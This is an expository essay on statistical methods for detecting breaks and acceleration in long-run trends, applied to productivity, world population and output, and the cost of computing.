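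A spurt contains two breaks, one up and one down, so a test for a single break can miss it or date it wrongly. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for finding several breaks. With 78 yearly growth rates, there are 73,150 ways to place three breaks but only 3,081 runs of consecutive years. Their algorithm computes the squared error for each run once, then finds the combination of runs with the lowest total. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test one break against none, then two against one, and so on until another break no longer improves the fit significantly.

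Hansen also describes a sequential version. If a series has two breaks and the analyst fits only one, the estimated date will be close to one of them, given enough data. The analyst then splits the series at that date and searches each part again. Economists have long used these methods to date changes in American productivity. Hansen (2001) applied them to durable-goods manufacturing in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*.

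### Smooth curves also fail the test

A break test chooses between a straight trend and a trend with kinks, so it can report a break in a series that curves smoothly. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves this for supralinear trends, whose slope keeps increasing. If the true trend is supralinear and the record is long enough, the test will almost certainly reject the straight line, and it will return a break date even though nothing happened on that date.

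Two straight lines fit a curve much better than one does, even when the curve has no kink. For a quadratic curve with no noise, fitting a separate line to each half of the record removes fifteen sixteenths of the squared error left by a single line. More data doesn't fix this. As the record grows, the share of error that a split removes shrinks towards zero if the true path is straight, but stays above some fixed minimum if the path curves.

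The paper is about global warming, but the mathematics also applies to a supralinear trend in the logarithm of output or computing speed. An economist who ran a break test late in a record of hyperbolic growth could easily find a "break", and splitting the record again might produce more of them, because each piece is curved too. Rejecting the no-break hypothesis is therefore good evidence that growth has not been constant, but it is not evidence of a sudden event.

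Vera-Valdés tests for acceleration without assuming a kink by adding a curved term, either t² or t·log t, to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. For temperatures from 1970 to 2025, the coefficient was positive and significant in all five major datasets, after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle. The two curves fit the past almost equally well but diverge afterwards. By 2050, the t² curve implies warming of 0.35 to 0.42°C per decade and the t·log t curve 0.27 to 0.31°C per decade, although their uncertainty bands overlap throughout.

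### Predicting data held back

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so a fairer test is to fit each curve to only the earlier data and compare how well they predict the later data. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates keeps one lucky forecast from determining the result.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* index of labour productivity runs from 1987 to 2024, which is long enough for a small test. One forecaster believes the trend is stable and predicts that growth over the next five years will match the average since 1987. Another believes that recent changes last and predicts the same growth as in the last five years.

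| Forecast made after | Stable-trend forecast | Recent-growth forecast | Actual growth over next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 2004 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 2009 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 2014 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 2019 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The recent-growth forecast comes closer four times out of six, but its average miss is larger, 0.83 points against 0.76, mostly because it projected that the fast growth before 2004 would continue. Its average squared miss, which gives large errors more weight, is slightly smaller. Six forecasts are too few to choose between these two rules, and they use revised data that nobody had at the time.

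This method needs enough later data to hide, so it can't reveal much about a break that began last year. The results also depend on the forecast horizon, since two curves that differ greatly over thirty years may give nearly identical forecasts for the next two years. This matters when interpreting, for example, Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves for AI capability scores.

### Ways to find a break that isn't there

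The choice of baseline can create an apparent break. In the Bureau's index, productivity grew 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, which is 0.9 percentage points faster than in the previous ten years but only 0.2 points faster than the average from 1987 to 2019. The same index gives a rate to 2024 of 1.4 percent a year if the period starts in 2020, when productivity was unusually high, and 2.6 percent if it starts in 2022, after a fall. The start date also matters for temperature. After allowing for repeated testing, Vera-Valdés found significant acceleration in all five datasets when the record started in 1955, but in only one when it started in 1975.

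Serial correlation is the tendency of high values to follow high values. It means that ten years of data contain less information than ten independent years would, and that a chance run of good years can look like a new trend. Vera-Valdés simulated 56 years of monthly data around a straight trend and tested for acceleration at the 5 percent level, with a standard correction for serial correlation. The test wrongly found acceleration 7.5 percent of the time when the errors were independent, and 31 percent of the time when each month carried over 95 percent of the previous month's error. One remedy is to simulate many straight-trend series with the same persistence as the real data and take the test's critical value from those simulations.

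Retesting a series whenever new data arrive also produces false alarms. Vera-Valdés tested 432 overlapping records, each a month longer than the last. After a correction for the repeated tests, three of the five datasets still showed acceleration, but it was first detected six to seven and a half years later than without the correction. The other two no longer showed it.

Choosing among series has a similar effect. If twenty unrelated series have no change in trend, the chance that at least one shows a rise of more than two standard errors is about 37 percent, and people tend to write about that one. A jump in a series chosen because it had just jumped needs to be confirmed with data that arrived after the choice.

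### How long detection takes

Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s percentage points, and the average then rises by d points. The standard error of an average over n years is s/√n. The rise exceeds two standard errors when

n > (2s / d)²

If s is 1.5 points, a one-point rise takes (2 × 1.5 / 1)², or nine, years to detect. A five-point rise takes 0.36 years by the same formula, so it shows in the first annual figure.

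The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points is very close to the measured one. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics index for private nonfarm business, yearly growth from 1988 to 2024 averaged 2.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.45 points. That gives 8.5 years, still nine when rounded up. Older figures are a little noisier. *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000* gives 1.6 points for the nonfarm sector, or eleven years. For total factor productivity since 1948, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data give about 1.7 points, or twelve years.

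The formula leaves out several things, most of which make detection slower. It treats the old average as known exactly, although the analyst has to estimate it. It treats each year as independent, although the labour productivity index has a serial correlation of about 0.25 from one year to the next. It also assumes that the analyst knew the date of the break in advance. Finally, the expected rise only just reaches the threshold after nine years, so the chance of having detected it by then is about even. The table shows how detection of a one-point rise changes when each assumption is relaxed, using the measured deviation of 1.45.

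| Assumption | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Basic formula | 9 |
| Old average estimated from 37 years | 11 |
| Serial correlation of 0.25 | 14 |
| Estimated average and serial correlation together | 22 |
| An 80 percent chance of detection | 18 |
| Date unknown, using the 8.68 threshold | 19 |

The last row is rough, since the sup-F test also requires estimating the old average. A short baseline is an even bigger problem. With only eight years of data before the break, the old average is so uncertain that a one-point rise would never be expected to reach two standard errors, however long the new trend lasted. However, the deviation and the serial correlation include past changes in trend, so they probably overstate the pure noise somewhat.

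A five-point rise would pass the two-standard-error threshold in its first year about 92 percent of the time. But judging from one year is still risky, because the calculation assumes ordinary years. In 2020, during the pandemic, productivity grew 5.5 percent, above the one-year threshold of 4.9. It then grew 2.0 percent in 2021 and fell 1.6 percent in 2022. With one more year of data, an analyst would have found the two-year average below its threshold.

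More recent growth is much less dramatic. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' slightly broader nonfarm business sector, growth was 2.1 percent in 2023, 2.9 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. The average is about 0.4 percentage points above the 2.0 percent norm, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these three years are compatible with either no change or a one-point rise.

Economists have tried to detect shifts sooner by adding other data. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich combine several economic series and report detecting shifts within a year or two. In a draft of related work, they found that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of a change. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning* (2025) uses a model of this kind, which detected the 1997 and 2005 shifts within about two years. In 2025, the model put the probability that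 the economy was in a high-growth period at 41 percent.

Two successes are encouraging but few, and both shifts are much clearer in hindsight. Edge, Laubach and Williams (*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, 2004) concluded that economists in the 1970s and 1990s struggled to tell lasting shifts from temporary ones as they happened. Later data revisions add to the difficulty. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that many large revisions to official American estimates of past productivity growth came a decade or more after the event. Waiting longer or using a better formula does not entirely remove this uncertainty.

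### What to fix in advance

Much of the room for error disappears if the analyst writes down five choices before seeing the data that will decide the question:

1. The series, with its publisher, sector and frequency. The analyst should choose it for what it measures and not for its latest movement, and should state whether first-published or revised figures count.
2. The baseline, with its first and last year. For American labour productivity this might be 1987 to 2019, which ends before the pandemic. A second baseline, also chosen in advance, shows how much the answer depends on the first.
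3. The size of the break, such as one percentage point or a doubling of the growth rate. "Faster growth" is too vague because almost any good year would satisfy it.
4. The duration, and the dates on which the analyst will run the test. For a one-point rise in annual productivity, anything under a decade is too short without supporting evidence. For a five-point rise, two or three years would do. Planned interim checks need a higher threshold.
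5. The rival explanations, each with an observation that would count in its favour. If labour productivity rises but TFP doesn't, an investment boom is the likelier cause. If a smooth curve predicts the held-back years as well as a kinked line does, the data give no reason to name a break date. If growth falls back before the stated duration is over, it was a spurt.

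## World output and population over the centuries

People most often see a hockey stick in world output over the last two thousand years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that draws on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling took. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Then the doubling time rose again to 20 years or more. Steady exponential growth would give equal doubling times, so the curve up to 1975 bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. People disagree about whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in a few jumps, and about why it stopped rising.

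### A population forecast for 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a smooth curve to world population. Biologists usually assume that a growing population slows down as its members compete for food. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. Their best fit to 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, was

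population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The curve makes population infinite in late 2026, and because the exponent is almost one, population doubles each time the years remaining until then halve. This is the feedback law with a strength of about one. The paper's title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this and meant the equation as an illustration to get attention.

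The curve nevertheless worked for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026*, a later check of the equation, finds that population fell below it around 2000. The curve gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, but the actual population was about 7 billion. In 2026, world population is a little over 8 billion.

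### More people, more ideas

An economic explanation for the curve came from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which combines two assumptions. An invention costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so if everyone has an equal chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: better technology leads to more people instead of richer people, because population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. Together these give

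population growth rate = constant × population

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. Growth was 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. That figure falls to 62 percent if longer periods are given more weight, because the unweighted result depends mostly on the fast growth of recent decades.

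A simpler check is to calculate the constant separately for different parts of Kremer's record. The last column of the table shows the value that makes his equation match the population at both the start and end of each period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth per year | Constant needed (percentage points per billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% | 2.6 |
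| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 0.4 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.51% | 0.6 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 | 0.74% | 0.4 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 | 1.88% | 0.5 |

The constant is fairly stable from 1500 onwards, as the theory requires, but it varies more than tenfold before that. Growth was also slower in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before it, although there were over three times as many people to have ideas. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land may explain some of the faster early growth. Growth clearly rose with population over the whole record, but the 92 percent figure makes the relationship look much tighter than it was.

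Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on the timing of growth. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, and it had. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The probability of all five regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 120. But larger regions may also have had more useful plants and animals, and the model fits some regions poorly. When Kremer set its constant to match the Old World, the model predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual density.

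### Why population growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). Dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly allows Kremer's model to account for this slowdown. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so accelerating technology eventually outpaces population growth, and income rises above subsistence.

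In poor societies, higher income lets more children survive. In richer ones, parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so people have fewer children. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 to 2.5 between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, so better technology no longer led to more people.

The growth rate showed this failure much earlier than the population level did. From about 1974, von Foerster's curve required population to grow faster than 1.9 percent a year, the average for the 1970s. Actual growth then declined, but population had been so far ahead of the curve that it stayed above it for another twenty years.

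### Separate eras or one acceleration

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats the history of world output as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as a smooth curve. A new way of living, such as farming, starts out as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest. The economy's overall growth rate hardly changes until the new part is large, and then it rises to the new part's rate.

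Hanson fitted two versions of a growth model to estimates of world output going back two million years. One adds four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, uses three and allows old and new ways of living to complement each other, which makes transitions more gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
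| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Farming begins to dominate around 4700 BC in both versions. In the first version, the unnamed era follows in 1730 and industry in 1903. In the preferred version, industry doesn't take over until 2020. Both versions have an average error of a little under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But both have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three, so a closer fit is not surprising.

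The preferred version has predicted growth poorly since then. It implies world growth of 5 to 6 percent a year by 2020, on the way to about 12 percent. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

Hanson also estimated how fast growth would be in a fourth era if the next jump resembled earlier ones. The preferred version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the other gives anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. The preferred version also implies that the new era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. These forecasts rest on only two or three past jumps, so they are very weak evidence about the speed or date of another.

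David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach and looked for a single law. The model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds randomness to the feedback law. Roughly,

growth rate = s × output^B + a constant + a random shock

Shocks have lasting effects, so an early plague can delay all later growth, and a lucky invention can bring it forward. Roodman fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and then simulated alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one simulation and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

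The estimate of B, the strength of the feedback, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never reaches infinity in the model is 1 in 10^69. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

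Those tiny odds against an explosion hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own tests show that it isn't. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than a smooth acceleration with random shocks would suggest. Since 1990, output has been well below the model's predictions. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of 8 to 9 percent in 2026, but the world economy is growing at roughly 3 percent.

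The model fails completely for income per person, the usual subject of hockey-stick charts. When it is fitted to that series, its median path explodes by 6600 BC. Other choices of data matter less. The median explosion date for output stays between 2041 and 2060 if the record starts a million years ago or uses annual figures after 1950. These dates are similar because the same law is fitted to similar data, so they aren't evidence that the law still holds.

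### Assumptions in the early figures

Both approaches depend on data that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that an equation with one variable and a few fixed parameters can describe ten thousand years of varied history. He argues that Kremer's main result shows only that population growth has risen, which was already known. A series of exponentials would also fit the data, as would three S-curves, each starting with a breakthrough. Garfinkel prefers a messier account, in which growth in each era is irregular and stays below some rough maximum.

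In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and especially liked Garfinkel's radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But he pointed out that growth doesn't have to be exactly proportional to output for a curve to reach infinity, so rejecting Kremer's version doesn't rule out such a curve. He also objected that nobody has a simple set of equations that produces separate episodes. This is a fair objection to the theory of growth eras, though history may not follow a simple equation.

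Better data might settle the matter, but the early figures are partly guesses. Roodman uses published error ranges for population of 25 percent either way in 1700, 75 percent in AD 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BC. The standard estimate for AD 1 is 170 million people. If the true number was 265 million, which is within the range, population didn't grow over the next thousand years, and the period would look like a long pause. If it was 85 million, population grew at 0.11 percent a year, more than twice the rate in Kremer's data, and the period would look like part of a steady acceleration.

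The datasets also share a source, so they are not independent checks on one another. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most long-run output series, also drew heavily on the atlas for his figures before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

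Estimates of early output are even less certain, because they multiply population by an assumed income per person. Roodman sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BC and assumes that it rose and fell with population between Maddison's few early estimates. His series therefore shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. DeLong (1998), the main source for Hanson's output series, estimated early income from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This method shows income per person rising in the first millennium, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly. Output series derived from population in this way can't independently confirm that population and output accelerated together.

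Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest population figures with two newer ones, one of which seems to contain an obvious mistake. It puts the population at half a million, but Roodman found that multiplying the area and population density it is based on gives nearly 10 million.

Kremer had a partial answer to these problems. Early growth rates may be wrong by a large proportion, but they were certainly tiny, so errors in them can't hide the overall rise. This supports some kind of acceleration, but it doesn't help distinguish a smooth curve from a few steps, which depends on details the data can't provide. Even the choice of end date can change the result. Kremer found no break in 1800 with all his data, but he could find one if he stopped in 1960.

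### When growth began in England

England has wage records from the Middle Ages onwards, so economists can estimate productivity there without assuming that people lived at subsistence. But wages alone are misleading, because when plague killed workers, each survivor had more land, and wages rose even if nobody had learned to farm better.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, separate the effects of population and productivity on wages from 1250 to 1870. They estimate how much wages normally change when population does, then look for wage changes that population can't explain. Suppose 10 percent fewer workers normally means 5 percent higher wages. If plague kills 30 percent of workers and wages rise by about 15 percent, productivity hasn't changed. If wages rise by 20 percent, productivity has probably improved.

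| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 0.5% |

Productivity therefore began to grow in 1600, well before steam engines or cotton mills, and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose political reforms some historians credit with starting growth. The Industrial Revolution then multiplied the growth rate by two and a half, but neither change looks explosive. The larger rise in living standards came later. Kremer estimates that income per person grew 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent a year at the end.

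The study's drafts suggest that the date when growth began is firmer than the date when it accelerated. All the versions have growth starting in 1600. The first, which Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin* (2021) quotes, has growth of 4 percent a decade until 1810 and then a rapid acceleration. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin* has 3 percent until 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The two drafts cover the same country and have the same authors and a similar method, but they place the industrial break about forty years apart.

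Output accelerated more than productivity did. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to land becoming less important in production. On a fixed amount of farmland, each extra worker adds less than the last, so population growth holds back output per person. Factories need little land, so this effect weakened as industry grew.

Nobody alive at the time could have measured the break in productivity growth. If annual growth had been as noisy as it is in modern American data, a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year would have taken about a century to exceed two standard errors, but the estimated period of faster growth lasted only fifty years. The study can identify this period because it compares those years with centuries of earlier data.

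### The chance of another break

The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise and stay higher after a very long period of near-stagnation. Any estimate of how often this happens depends almost entirely on how one counts time. If there have been two great accelerations since 10,000 BC, farming and industry, that is one every 6,000 calendar years, or about a 2 percent chance of another in any given century.

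Hanson's approach measures time by the growth of the economy instead. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BC to 2019, or nearly eight times for each of the two accelerations. At today's pace it doubles about five times a century, which raises the chance to nearly half. Hanson's method makes sense if a larger economy makes new discoveries more likely, and the first method makes sense if breakthroughs are accidents, but two accelerations are too few to tell which is right.

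The feedback loop between population and technology no longer works, so its past strength is weak evidence about whether growth will accelerate again. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration, since it could do the work that extra people used to do. Predicting whether it will requires evidence about AI, which population figures from the Roman Empire don't provide.

History is more informative about how quickly growth accelerates. England's productivity growth took more than two centuries to rise from zero to half a percent a year. Over roughly another century, the doubling time of world output then fell from 100 years to 15. A modest rise in the growth rate, of about one percentage point, has good precedents, but growth has never gone from a few percent a year to 30 percent within a decade or two. That doesn't make such a jump impossible, since the growth that came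 after 1900 was also faster than any before it.

A self-reinforcing economy could also end in collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations, output accelerates as before but uses up natural resources faster than they recover. The resources run out when the economy is close to exploding, and output falls to zero. Until shortly before then, its growth looks like the start of an explosion.

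## The cost and speed of computing

Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about seven trillion times as much computing in 2006 as in 1850, and almost all of that gain came after the Second World War. This is the clearest hockey stick of any series in this debate, though computing also has one of the best-documented slowdowns.

### One unit for clerks and microchips

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measures computing power, whether of a clerk or a microprocessor, in multiples of a single unit. One unit is the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

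Nearly all commercial machines before World War II could only add, so their speed of addition is a fair measure of their performance. In a test published by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which was six times as fast. For computers from the mid-1940s, Nordhaus used formulas that combine calculating speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine can handle. Recent computers have benchmark scores, which measure how fast a machine runs a standard set of programs, such as compressing a file or playing chess. Reference machines link one measure to the next. One of them, the VAX 11-780 minicomputer, has about 150 million times the computing power of a person with a pencil.

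To estimate the hourly cost of a computer, Nordhaus assumed that owning one costs 10 percent of its value a year in interest and 10 percent in wear, and that people use it for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 machine then costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus operating costs.

Small errors could add up over the index's many links, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain directly. A colleague had an ordinary Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

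The data from before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. But an error that large, spread over the 95 years from 1850 to 1945, would change the estimated growth rate by only about 1.2 percentage points a year.

### The break of the 1940s

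Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The table converts those results into the yearly rise in price-performance.

| Period | Rise in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
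| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

A break in 1944 fits best, though the data are also consistent with the years on either side. The change in slope at 1945 has an F-statistic of about 46, far above the 8.68 required for statistical significance when the break date is chosen by searching the data.

Growth rose from about 1 percent a year before the war to about 50 percent within a few years, and it stayed above 20 percent for the next six decades. The prewar rate has a standard error of one percentage point, so it makes little sense to say that growth rose ninetyfold.

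Computing sped up because electronic computers replaced moving parts with vacuum tubes, and later with transistors and microprocessors. The best machines before World War II were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo, adding 50 numbers in 75 seconds while the operator took 120.

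After the break, growth slowed for forty years, then more than quadrupled around 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch in the middle. The 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, cannot explain the start of fast growth, which had already begun by then. Moore's law, in its usual form, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's chips kept to that rate for decades. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the count rose from 2,300 on the first logic chip in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000, or one doubling about every two years.

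### Gray's three eras

In the lecture *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) gave a smoother history of computing, in which progress sped up at each stage. He reported that price-performance doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with transistors, and every year once manufacturers could put very large numbers of them on one chip.

Nordhaus's data give almost exactly the same doubling times if they are averaged over Gray's eras:

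| Gray's era | Doubling time in Gray | Doubling time in Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1960 | 7 years | 7.0 years |
| 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1985–1999 | 1 year | 1.0 years |

So the two records agree, and the authors describe them differently because they divided them at different points. Growth in Gray's first era averaged about 10 percent a year, but that average combines 55 years of near-stagnation with 15 years of growth above 50 percent. The average for the second era likewise obscures a long slowdown. Gray also attributed the latest doubling time partly to software, which improved about 40 percent a year while hardware improved 60 percent. With hardware alone, the doubling time would have been about 18 months.

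Other estimates show faster growth before the war, which would make the bend less sharp. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimates that machines improved a thousandfold over hand calculation from 1900 to 1940, or 19 percent a year, and then a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, or 41 percent a year. Kurzweil estimates even faster early growth, with a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950. If they are right, the growth rate only doubled around the time of the war. Nordhaus's figures seem safer because a thousandfold gain by 1940 is hard to reconcile with an abacus beating an electric calculator in 1946, but any estimate of how long and flat the hockey stick's shaft is depends on data from a few old machines.

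### Is the growth superexponential?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests for acceleration more formally. It uses six series covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, three for performance and three for performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so omitting a machine that set no record can't distort it.

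They fitted this curve to each series:

y^λ = 1 + λ(α + βt)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the curve's starting point and speed, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic and follows the feedback law from the growth models, with λ equal to −e. The fit also allowed for serial correlation, which makes a false finding of acceleration less likely.

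λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the authors rejected steady exponential growth. The estimated dates of infinite performance were too uncertain to be useful.

That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Two exponentials with one break between them also fitted all six series significantly better than a single exponential. After a penalty for its extra parameters, this curve scored better than the smooth curve in five of the six. Kurzweil's preferred version, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, scored worse than the smooth curve in four. The differences were too small to choose a winner, and Nagy and colleagues didn't choose one. Their data show that growth was faster at the end of the record than at the beginning, but Nordhaus's single break would also produce that difference, so the data don't show that growth was still speeding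 up.

Later data can distinguish between these explanations, because doubling times must keep getting shorter if growth is smoothly superexponential. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber added newer processors to the source data that Nagy and colleagues had used. The trend in calculations per dollar stayed roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, with no sign of further acceleration.

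For about 20 years, the capacity of DRAM, the standard memory chip, grew by 59 percent a year, with each new generation holding four times as much as the last and arriving three years later. From 1998 growth slowed to 41 percent a year, a doubling every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once, or 19 percent a year. Hard drives had become cheaper for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat. Doubling times had begun to lengthen in some of these technologies before the 2011 paper appeared.

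### A constant rate for each technology

A large body of research finds no acceleration. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review decades of measurements covering about 30 technologies and conclude that each improves at its own constant percentage rate, with random variation. They treat the S-curves in shorter records as temporary features of single products or firms.

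It cites Nordhaus as evidence for constant rates, even though his main finding was a break in the rate. The definition of a technology probably accounts for much of the conflict. Singh and colleagues count something as one technology only if it performs one function using one body of knowledge. A gear-driven calculator and a microprocessor perform the same function but use different knowledge, so they are different technologies. Each can improve at a constant rate, while improvement in computing as a whole speeds up whenever one technology replaces another that was improving more slowly. Hanson explained the growth of the world economy in the same way, as a sequence of separate exponentials.

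Singh and colleagues then estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, based on how central each technology's patents are in the patent citation network. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 229 percent for some network software. These figures can't settle the dispute about acceleration because the method gives each technology a single rate. But they suggest that a break in the trend might come from software, which makes up most of the fastest-improving technologies.

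It's also unclear whether time or production drives the improvement. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that this rule predicts costs about as well as assuming they fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules make the same predictions when production grows exponentially.

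A production boom would make costs fall faster under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, but not under Moore's law, which ties it to time. Suppose cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production takes four years to double, cost falls about 5 percent a year. If manufacturers rush to meet demand and it doubles every year, cost falls 20 percent a year. Studies of military production in the Second World War, which Singh and colleagues cite, attribute falling costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. If computer chips behave the same way, a rush to build AI hardware could speed up their improvement somewhat, but less than Wright's law alone implies.

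### Why processors stopped getting faster

For about thirty years, chip makers had relied on a rule called Dennard scaling, under which a chip's power use depends on its area and not on how many transistors it holds. A transistor's power use is roughly its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt) times the square of its voltage, times the number of switches per second. Shrink every dimension by 30 percent and twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Capacitance and voltage each fall 30 percent, and each transistor can switch about 40 percent faster. Its power use becomes

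0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

of what it was. Twice as many transistors, each running 40 percent faster, therefore use no more power than before.

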